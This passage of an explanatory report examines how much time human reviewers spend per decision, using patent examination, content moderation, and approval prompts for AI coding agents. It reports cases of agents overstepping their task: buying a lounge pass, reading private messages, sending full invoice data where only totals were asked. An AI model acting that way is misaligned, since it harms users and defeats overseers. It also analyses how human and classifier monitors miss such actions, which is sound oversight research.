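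Frakes and Wasserman avoid this by comparing each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. The applications should be about equally difficult in both periods, because supervisors generally assign them at random within a technical group. As a check, they looked at two features that an examiner cannot change: whether the applicant was a large organisation and whether it had first applied in Europe or Japan. Neither changed much with promotion.

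However, promotion brings experience and higher pay as well as a change in hours. Grant rates jumped at each promotion but eventually fell while the examiner stayed at the same grade, even though experience and pay kept rising. Reduced supervision is harder to rule out, because the last two promotions let examiners sign off more of their own work, which might make them less careful. Grant rates also rose at earlier promotions without any such formal change, though supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks. The findings are also less certain for the lowest grades, where most examiners move up within a year or so and the effects of promotion and experience are hard to separate.

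Lack of time pushed examiners towards approval because the law requires them to grant an application if they cannot give reasons for rejecting it. A person reviewing AI agents' actions is in a similar position if approval takes one click and rejection requires an explanation.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) extends the patent finding to human review of AI output. When there is more work than reviewers can handle, either some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review, and reviewers catch fewer errors in both cases. The patent study covers only the second case, and patent examiners have hours for each item, while a content moderator may have seconds. To compare reviewing fewer agent actions with reviewing each one less thoroughly, an organisation needs an estimate of how error detection rises with review time.

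### A model of time and detection

The simplest model comes from the search for submarines. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician who worked for the US Navy during the Second World War, calculated the chance that a patrol searching an area at random would find its target. The same reasoning applies to a reviewer looking for a fault. Suppose that in every second of review, a fault that the reviewer has not yet found has the same small chance, 1/τ, of coming to light. The chance that it remains hidden after t seconds is (1 − 1/τ) multiplied by itself t times, which is close to exp(−t/τ) when τ is large. The detection rate is therefore

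d(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

Here τ (the Greek letter tau) is the time in which a reviewer catches 63% of faults. The reviewer catches 63% of the remaining faults in the next τ seconds, for a total of 86%, and the total reaches 95% after 3τ seconds. Each additional second adds less than the one before. When reviews are short compared with τ, detection rises almost in proportion to time, which would fit the steady rate of defects per hour that SmartBear reported.

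The value of τ depends on the work. If a programmer reading 200 lines an hour catches half of the defects, the formula gives a τ of about 26 seconds per line. At 500 lines an hour, the same programmer would catch 24% of them. This is only an illustration, since one data point can't show whether the formula's curve has the right shape. The example of the company with 10,000 agent actions a day uses an assumed τ of 60 seconds per action.

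Reviewers can catch a fault only in an action that they review. If they choose actions at random, the share of all faults that they catch is

c = s × d(t)

where s is the sampling rate. With the company's 40 hours of review a day, spending 14.4 seconds on every action catches 21% of faults. Spending 144 seconds on one action in ten raises the detection rate to 91%, but only for a tenth of the actions, so it catches 9% of the total.

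In this version of the model, spreading review time as thinly as possible is always best, because the first second on a new action is worth more than another second on an action that someone has already begun to review. Taken literally, the model would justify glancing at every action for a fraction of a second.

Reviewers cannot work like that, because they need time to understand what they are looking at. SmartBear advises spending at least five minutes on any change, even a single line. Suppose a reviewer of agent actions needs 10 seconds to read in before any fault can become visible. For reviews longer than that, the detection rate becomes

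d(t) = 1 − exp(−(t − 10)/τ)

and for shorter ones it is zero. Reviewing every action for 14.4 seconds now leaves only 4.4 seconds to look for faults, and the share caught drops from 21% to 7%. The plan with 144 seconds on one action in ten hardly changes.

| Actions reviewed | Time on each | Faults caught with no reading in | Faults caught with 10 seconds of reading in |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.4 seconds | 21% | 7% |
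| 35% | About 42 seconds | 17% | 14% |
| 10% | 144 seconds | 9% | 9% |
| 1% | 24 minutes | 1% | 1% |

All four plans use 40 hours and have the same attention per action. If a reviewer needs 10 seconds to read in to each item, the best plan catches 14 times as many faults as the worst and twice as many as a quick look at everything. A company that reports only that its agents' actions get 14.4 seconds of attention each therefore tells readers very little about how many faults it catches.

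### Spreading or concentrating review

The best review time does not depend on how many hours the company has, as long as it has too few to give every action that much time. Since the sampling rate is a/t, where a is attention per action, the share of faults caught is

c = a × d(t) / t

For any given a, this is highest when d(t)/t, the detection rate per second of review, is highest. If τ is 60 seconds and the reviewer first spends 10 seconds reading in, d(t)/t peaks at about 42 seconds.

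If the company cut its review time to 20 hours a day, it should therefore keep each review at 42 seconds and review half as many actions, about 17% of the total. It would then catch 7% of faults. Spreading the 20 hours over every action would leave 7.2 seconds each, which is less than the reading-in time, so reviewers would catch nothing. Reviewing all 10,000 actions for 42 seconds each would take about 116 hours a day, and the company should lengthen every review only if it has more time than that.

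When reviewers need longer to understand each action, it is better to review fewer actions and spend longer on each. If understanding an action took a full minute, the best plan would be to spend about 129 seconds on each of 11% of actions, which would catch 8% of faults. SmartBear's five-minute minimum would limit the company to reviewing 480 actions a day.

Much of this preparation could consist of learning what the agent was trying to do, which is the same for every step of a task. Someone who reviews 60 actions from one session in order might need to learn this only once, rather than 60 times for actions from 60 different sessions. If 10 seconds of preparation were enough for the whole session, a reviewer averaging 14.4 seconds per action would again catch about 21% of the faults in it. Reviewing whole sessions can therefore make better use of the same hours than reviewing single actions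 from many sessions, although it covers fewer tasks.

Choosing actions by risk could help more. Dao and colleagues built a model that predicts whether an agent's pull request will need a lot of review. It makes the prediction when the agent submits the pull request, using simple features such as file types and the size of the change. The 20% of pull requests that it ranked highest included 69% of those that needed the most effort.

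Suppose a similar model could pick out 20% of the company's actions that contained 69% of the faults. In forty hours, reviewers could spend 72 seconds on each of those actions and would catch 44% of all faults. If they spent the same time on a random 20%, they would catch 13%. But Dao and colleagues predicted comments and reviews, and a change that attracts discussion is not necessarily faulty. A fault in an action that looks harmless would also escape review unless the company kept some review time for random checks.

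### What the model assumes

The formula gives a reviewer the same chance of finding a still-hidden fault in every second after the initial reading-in period. Real reviewers search in some order. They may start with the riskiest part of a change, which makes the early seconds more productive, or read from top to bottom and reach the fault last. The formula also leaves out fatigue, which can lower detection as a session goes on, and time lost to false alarms.

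It also uses one value of τ for every fault and every reviewer. Suppose half the faults are obvious, with a τ of 20 seconds, and half are subtle, with a τ of 600 seconds. Excluding reading-in time, a 42-second review catches 88% of the obvious faults and 7% of the subtle ones, or 47% overall. Extending the review to 144 seconds catches almost all the obvious faults but only 21% of the subtle ones. If the subtle faults are more harmful, a plan that maximises the number of faults caught may be a poor way to prevent harm.

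For these reasons, the 42-second figure is not a recommendation. A company would have to estimate its own τ and reading-in time by giving reviewers different amounts of time for comparable items, ideally assigned at random. It could not rely on its ordinary review log, because reviewers spend more time on difficult items.

### When more time adds nothing

The model also implies that a reviewer with enough time will eventually find every fault. This fails when the reviewer does not know what a fault looks like or cannot see the evidence for it. One way to allow for such cases is to multiply the detection rate by k, the share of faults that the reviewer could recognise with unlimited time:

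d(t) = k × [1 − exp(−(t − 10)/τ)]

If k is 0.5 and the company reviews one action in ten for 144 seconds each, it catches 4.5% of all faults. Doubling the review time to 288 seconds takes another 40 hours a day and raises this only to 5.0%. If better training or evidence raised k to 0.75, the company would catch 6.7% in the original 40 hours.

A reviewer may need evidence that the item does not contain. Patent examiners have to search the prior art because an application does not show whether someone else has already published the invention, however long they study it. Similarly, an agent's edit may look correct but rest on a wrong assumption about the customer's data. The engineer at Bashi AI who found an unreliable test by running it might never have noticed the problem by reading the change for longer.

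Written instructions can supply some of the missing evidence. Without them, a reviewer who sees that a function converts temperatures correctly still cannot tell whether anyone wanted that conversion. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, the AI labels included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background.

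Knowledge can also come from training and practice. Fagan observed that people need to learn how to find errors, not just be told to find them. The inspection teams studied which types of error had been most common in recent inspections and used checklists of clues to each type. Patent examiners also seem to improve with practice. By their ninth year at GS-14, their grant rate was more than 5 percentage points lower than just after promotion, although they had no more time per application. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that the examiners had learned to build better grounds for rejection.

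## Seconds per decision in content moderation

Content moderators decide whether posts, videos and comments break a platform's rules, often with only seconds for each item. Their work resembles reviewing AI agents because, on most large platforms, software makes most of the decisions and people handle the rest.

### Quotas and quality checks

Platforms outsource much of their content moderation to companies in lower-wage countries. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes typical moderators as reviewing hundreds of items a day and deciding each in seconds, relying on their memory of complex policies that often change.

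Many moderators work through a queue that software fills. At Meta, the software ranks items by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without* found, in fieldwork in India that included 38 interviews, that employers set moderators targets for both quantity and quality. The quantity target determines the average handling time, the industry term for average review time per item. A quota of 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift allows 19.2 seconds per item, or 16.8 if the moderator takes an hour of breaks.

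The quality target is usually an accuracy score, which is the share of a sample of the moderator's decisions that a second person considers correct. Meta, for example, regularly audits random samples of its reviewers' decisions, comparing them with how it expects its policies to be enforced. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Blame Your Indian Content Moderator*, one interviewee describes receiving a quality report every day.

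### How moderators in India met their quotas

Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 content moderators in India for *To let content be or not be* (*New Media & Society*, 2025) and used screen-sharing to watch some of them work. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that the moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), the researchers' article for general readers, adds that they had to be at least 95% accurate.

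Moderators often chose whichever option took the least time. One moderator's software took four steps to "de-rank" an item (make it less visible) but only two to remove a post or end a live stream. She skipped items marked for de-ranking, such as impersonations, and they often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. On some platforms, moderators were more likely to remove such items. The extra two steps therefore left some harmful content up and led moderators to remove some milder content.

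Another moderator's supervisor had told her to leave no words highlighted by the software on a profile, and she deleted them without considering the context. The software that fills the queue often separates an item from the conversation around it, so a moderator may be unable to tell a joke from an insult however long she looks. Over time, moderators reduced the platforms' long guidelines to a short list of clear violations they could remember.

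Sixteen interviews can show how a quota shapes decisions, but not how often those decisions are wrong. They also cannot separate the quota's effect from those of low pay, little training and insecure work. One freelance moderator's work group received a message that anyone who could not meet the targets could leave. With more secure jobs, these moderators might have spent longer on difficult items and accepted a lower count.

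### Why an average hides the hard cases

Some decisions take longer than others even when nobody is enforcing a quota. In *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) timed 1,854 US adults, who were not professional moderators, as each compared 15 pairs of invented social media posts. For each pair, they chose the post more likely to break a policy against hateful conduct. The posts varied in topic, the author's apparent identity and whether they contained a slur, among other features.

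Participants took a median of 11.2 seconds per pair and a mean of 15.1. They took 4.5 seconds longer when both posts used the same slur or neither used one, because they had to weigh less obvious differences. They were fastest when one post contained a racist or homophobic term and the other was innocuous. Davidson paired the posts at random, so differences between participants are unlikely to explain the extra time.

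The experiment does not show whether taking longer led to better choices. Participants also received a fixed payment and could slow down when they needed to. A moderator with a quota can do the same only by saving time on easy items. Suppose three moderators each review 1,350 easy items and 150 hard ones in eight hours:

| Moderator | Time on each easy item | Time on each hard item | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
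| Treats every item alike | 19.2 seconds | 19.2 seconds | 19.2 seconds |
| Saves time for hard items | 12 seconds | 84 seconds | 19.2 seconds |
| Passes quickly over hard items | 20.8 seconds | 5 seconds | 19.2 seconds |

An employer that records only the average cannot tell them apart.

Automation adds to the problem because it often leaves people with the most complex and distressing cases, as HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) notes. In the first half of 2025, software made 81% of Facebook's removals in the EU, counting ordinary posts but not advertisements or marketplace listings. It made 99% of the removals for spam but only 15% of those for bullying and harassment. As a result, bullying and harassment accounted for 6% of all removals but 26% of those that were not automated.

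Suppose software takes over 900 of the 1,350 easy items in the example. The moderator who saves time for hard items now needs an average of 30 seconds for each of the 600 items that remain. If the quota keeps the average unchanged at 19.2 seconds and easy items still take 12 seconds each, the time for each hard item falls by half, to about 41 seconds.

In Davidson's study, three AI models produced longer reasoning on the pairs that people took longer to compare. Davidson proposes using the length of a model's reasoning to identify cases that need human review. A platform could also use it to set a longer handling time for those cases.

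### What platforms report in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to send a public database a record of each decision that restricts a user's content or account. They must also publish summary reports, which have followed a common template since the second half of 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* describes the volume of decisions as now easy to compare across platforms.

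*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight social media platforms' first reports in the new format with the 630 million database records they submitted for the same six months. It found that the two often didn't match. TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative to enforce its own rules, but the database contained 169 million. LinkedIn reported 4 million, and the database had about 150,000.

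The share of decisions that people made is also uncertain. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, although it made many of them almost instantly.

Platforms also report how well their automated systems perform. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of rule-breaking items that the software catches.

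| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| X | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Facebook's software can miss nearly half of all violations and still have an accuracy that rounds to 1.00, because violations are rare. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, the company removed less than 1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Suppose 5,000 of a million posts break the rules. Software with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 2,600 of them, miss 2,400 and wrongly flag about 108 other posts. It would make about 2,508 mistakes in a million decisions, an accuracy of 99.7%.

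These figures are for software. For human reviewers, Meta's 2025 report describes the audits but does not publish an error rate. It does give reversal rates, which depend heavily on which decisions they cover. Meta later reversed 4.1% of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, it restored about 35 posts for every 100 complaints about a removal, and independent dispute bodies reversed 60% of the 491 decisions they ruled on. People are more likely to contest decisions they think are wrong, so the rates for complaints and disputes probably overstate the overall error rate. The 4.1% figure may understate it, because some people never complain.

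Reversal rates and reviewer numbers also vary by language. For Facebook and Instagram together, Meta listed 635 reviewers for German, three for Estonian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. It reversed 24.7% of automated actions on Facebook content in Maltese, the highest rate of any official EU language, but only 6.3% in Irish, one of the lowest. A low rate could mean that the software makes few mistakes in Irish, or that few people notice and correct them. Checking the Maltese reviewer's decisions would require a second Maltese speaker, but Meta listed none.

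### TikTok's implied seconds per decision

None of these figures measures the time a person spends on an item. Meta reports a median of 9.2 hours to act on a notice of illegal content, but this includes the time the notice waited. An outsider can try to estimate review time from the number of moderators and the number of decisions.

TikTok removed around 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review, and had 3,738 moderators covering the region, according to the trade publication Social Media Today. Turning these figures into seconds requires several assumptions:

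1. All 3,738 moderators work full time and only on EU content.
2. Each works 115 days in the half-year and spends six hours a day actively reviewing.
3. People made all of the removals that were not automated, which is 5.9% of 104 million, or about 6.1 million.

Together the moderators would do 2.58 million hours of review, or about 9.3 billion seconds. The time per item depends on which items are counted.

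| Items counted | Number | Human time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Removals by people | 6.1 million | 25 minutes |
| Items people reviewed, if they removed one in ten | 61 million | 151 seconds |
| All removals | 104 million | 89 seconds |
| All uploads, if TikTok removed 0.5% of them | 20.8 billion | 0.45 seconds |

The 0.5% is the share of uploaded videos that TikTok removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The EU total probably also includes comments, so the last row is only a rough guide.

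The removal figures don't count items that moderators review and leave up, so moderators almost certainly spend less than 25 minutes on each item they remove. If TikTok's moderators worked at the Indian moderators' pace of 19.2 seconds an item, they would review about 484 million items in the half-year and remove one in 79. The choice of what to count changes the result more than three-thousandfold, whereas assuming four hours of active review a day instead of six would lower every figure in the table by a third.

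To calculate handling time properly, an outsider would need the number of items people reviewed, including those they left up, and the hours they spent reviewing. A breakdown by type of item would show whether hard cases got more time.

Changes over time are hard to interpret too. The number of TikTok moderators for the EU has fallen by 41% since October 2024, when it was 6,354. But TikTok began including comments in its count of removals in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Adding millions of comments would lower the average time per removal even if moderators worked as before. Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between two reports in 2026, according to Social Media Today. Without a count of items reviewed, nobody outside the company can tell whether the remaining moderators have to work faster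 or have fewer items to review.

### What low and high figures show

A very low figure can prove that people did not look at most items. If a person needs at least t_min seconds to look at an item at all, the formula a = s × t puts a ceiling on the sampling rate:

s ≤ a / t_min

Moderators had an average of 0.45 seconds per upload. If each look took at least five seconds, they could have seen at most 9% of uploads. Likewise, a company whose reviewers spend an average of half a second per AI agent action cannot truthfully claim that a person checks each one, unless a person can check an action in half a second.

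The limit also applies to single decisions. Someone who reads four words a second gets through about 77 words in 19.2 seconds, so a moderator who decides on a 500-word post in that time has not read all of it. When X labels a decision made almost instantly after posting as manual, either the label is wrong or nobody had time to read the post first.

A high figure proves much less. TikTok averaged 89 seconds of human time per removal, but no person reviewed 94.1% of the removals before they happened, and the moderators spent their time on other items. Even when moderators spend time on the right item, they may not spend it thinking. If each step in the Indian moderator's software took three seconds, de-ranking a post would take six seconds longer than removing it because of the extra clicks.

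### Accuracy as agreement

Moderators' accuracy scores, which platforms can cite to answer concerns about speed, measure agreement with a supervisor or auditor, who may also be wrong. The moderator who deleted every highlighted word was following her supervisor's instructions. If that supervisor checked her work, she could score 100% while deleting harmless jokes.

Suppose a moderator makes the right decision with probability p and a checker with probability q. Each has two options, such as removing an item or leaving it up, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected score is

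agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If a moderator and a checker are each right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of items, and the moderator misses a 95% target despite being as good as the checker. If the checker is right 95% of the time, only a perfect moderator would average 95%. Moderators who regularly score above 95% therefore either have mostly easy items, on which both are nearly always right, or tend to make the same mistakes as their checkers. A checker who sees the moderator's decision first may also be inclined to accept it.

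The mix of items can inflate the score as well. If only 5% of the items in a queue break the rules, a moderator who leaves everything up scores 95% even when the checker makes no mistakes, despite a detection rate of zero. A score based on completed decisions also leaves out skipped items, so the moderator who avoided de-ranking would not score lower for doing so.

### The case for fast decisions

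Platforms have good reasons to decide simple items quickly. A harmful post can reach more people for every hour it stays up, which is why Meta gives priority to content that is spreading fast. Many items are also copies of content already reviewed, so another minute of a person's attention may add nothing. Meta's software compares new posts with content the company has already found to break its rules, and typically removes exact or near-identical matches. When Meta receives duplicate notices about illegal content, it applies the original human decision to all of them.

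Spending longer on easy items also leaves less time for harder ones. In the example with 1,350 easy items, an extra ten seconds on each would take nearly four hours of an eight-hour shift.

The case for quick decisions is weaker when an item only looks simple. Meta treats nudity as a category that reviewers can judge without knowing the language, and software made 94% of Facebook's removals for nudity and sexual activity in the first half of 2025. Yet the number of these posts that Facebook restored was more than half the number it received complaints about, and about 8% of the number it removed. For hateful conduct, where software made only about half of the removals, the number restored was 2.5% of the number removed. People may complain more readily about one category than the other, and not every restored post had been removed by mistake. But a platform that sets handling times by how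 quickly people or software can decide, without checking how often those decisions are wrong, may allow too little time for items that need more.

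## What repeated approval requests do to attention

Developers who use coding agents can take as long as they like over an approval request, unlike content moderators, who work to quotas. Yet according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, the requests it makes before running a command or changing a file. Either almost all the requests are harmless or people have stopped reading them. Anthropic tested the second possibility by placing a dangerous command among the routine ones.

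### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

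Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, decides in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures follow from that:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
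| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it let through, where a second check was most needed.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. But tiredness within the session cannot explain most of the mistaken approvals, because even testers who saw the command early approved it about 83% of the time.

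### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default in Claude Code. The testers were not working on their own code and could reasonably assume nothing of value was at risk. A developer connected to a live customer database might read more carefully, in which case the experiment understates how many dangerous commands people catch in real work. Even if the true figure were three times as high, it would be 41%, less than half of auto mode's.

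Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of testers. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor decided when to make the swap. If the swap came after a fixed time, the testers who had already passed 50 prompts would have been the fastest clickers, who might have missed the command whenever it appeared.

The 89% figure also needs careful interpretation, because these commands were meant to be obvious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. When it missed one, it had usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope unclear.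 The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation requests do not keep people safe, but his *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that auto mode would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

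People can do much better when the danger is common and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who reviewed actions one at a time blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, although they spent only about eight seconds on each decision.

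Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, so nobody had to interpret a command. The higher share of bad actions may also have helped reviewers. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research on sustained attention, describes an experiment in which targets made up between 2% and 36% of what people saw. People detected a larger share of the targets when targets were more common, but they also raised more false alarms. A detection rate measured with frequent faults may therefore overestimate how reliably reviewers would catch serious faults from an agent that rarely makes them.

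### Lost sensitivity, reluctance and not looking

Psychologists have studied declining attention since 1948, when Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a clock-like dial for occasional irregular movements of its hand. They missed more of these movements after the first half hour, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate report that a break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

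A person's detection rate can fall because they become less able to tell a target from everything else (a loss of sensitivity) or because they want stronger evidence before they respond (a stricter criterion). Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that the detection rate alone cannot separate these causes. It takes the false alarm rate as well, which for permission prompts is the share of harmless requests that a person refuses. A loss of sensitivity raises false alarms, while a stricter criterion lowers them. The standard measure is

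sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle.

Anthropic's testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts early on, their sensitivity, or ability to tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones, was 0.93. If they later refused only 0.5% of harmless prompts, their sensitivity was still 0.93, and they had only become more reluctant to refuse anything. If they still refused 3%, their sensitivity had fallen to 0.24, and they could barely tell the two kinds apart. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so its results fit either explanation.

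Two of the first studies to separate these causes reached opposite conclusions in 1963, and researchers have disagreed since then about which matters more. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites recent work that attributes much of the decline to a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate also discuss a simpler possibility, that people sometimes stop looking. This seems especially likely with permission prompts. A developer who clicks "approve" without reading approves dangerous and harmless requests alike, and the log still records a decision each time.

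Automation bias could explain why so many testers approved the command even early on, since it doesn't depend on tiredness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Refusing an agent's request also takes effort, because the work stops until the agent finds another way.

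Evidence from medicine suggests that the content of requests matters as well as their number. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed more than a million software reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, shown to 112 clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to act on a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients did not ignore more reminders, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months.

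If permission prompts work the same way, removing repeated and pointless requests would help more than reducing reviewers' overall workload. However, the study compared clinicians who differed in other ways. Approving a prompt also lets an agent act, while ignoring a reminder leaves things as they are.

### What an approval rate hides

A 97% approval rate is weak evidence about reviewers' attention because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a second AI agent to review requests from its coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted a user for approval. The reviewing agent, which does not get tired, approved 713 of them, or 99%.

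Let p be the share of requests that a person should refuse, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Then

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − d)

If 1% of requests are bad and reviewers reject 2.5% of the good ones, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad requests approves 97.4% of all requests, and one who catches 90% approves 96.6%. A company that tracks only approval rates could hardly tell the two reviewers apart.

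By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people who use AI agents, only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they choose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust.

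### Why users reject plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Users evidently read at least some of them, which suggests that an agent might get better oversight by asking for fewer, larger decisions. A developer who spends two minutes on a single plan gives the agent's work the same attention per action as one who spends 12 seconds on each of ten prompts, but has time to think about what the agent is trying to do.

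The 39% is not a detection rate, though, because most rejected plans are probably not dangerous. The user may reject a plan because they want a different design or left something out of the instructions, and a plan is easy to change before the work begins. Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it.

Asking for approval less often may not by itself help reviewers catch more bad actions. In another version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the 18 actions automatically and referred the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each decision instead of eight, but they blocked 53.9% of the bad actions, no more than participants who had to decide on all 18. A day of 18 actions may have been too short for fatigue to matter in either group.

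Plans may get more scrutiny partly because they contain more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information. The most common prompts give the least, often just a one-line command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and linked 31 of them to uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

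Reading an approval prompt for longer would not help if the prompt leaves out what the reviewer needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows what went into the file can see the fault.

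Hossain and colleagues tested what reviewers need to see by dividing 80 volunteers equally among four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Median time per decision | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% |
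| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Volunteers given more information took longer and approved fewer unsafe requests. Showing the consequence took less time than showing the log and appeared to reduce unsafe approvals further, but the study was too small to be sure of that reduction. In the earlier model of review time, better prompts raise k, the share of faults that a reviewer could recognise with unlimited time. Volunteers given the short description missed more than half of the unsafe requests in a session of about 20 minutes, so an approval system can perform badly even before its users have had time to tire.

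### Reviewers who see agents' code for months

Attention might also decline over months of working with agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. As the reviewers gained experience, they approved more and commented less:

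| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments fell by 22%. Comparing the first and second halves of each reviewer's history gives a smaller rise in the approval rate, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

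The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of this is time in a queue, so the increase doesn't mean that reviewers read more slowly. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had built up a backlog or given agents' work a lower priority.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers inspect less because earlier changes turned out fine. They also consider justified trust, in which reviewers approve more because they have learned from experience that the code is good. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so size does not explain the rise in approvals. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the calendar date did,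 which counts against steady improvement in the agents as the main cause. But each reviewer gained experience as the months passed, so the two are hard to separate.

Yu and colleagues' main argument for habituation is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They reason that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. But reviewers can read carefully without commenting. If agents improved, or if reviewers learned which tasks to give them, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers stayed just as careful.

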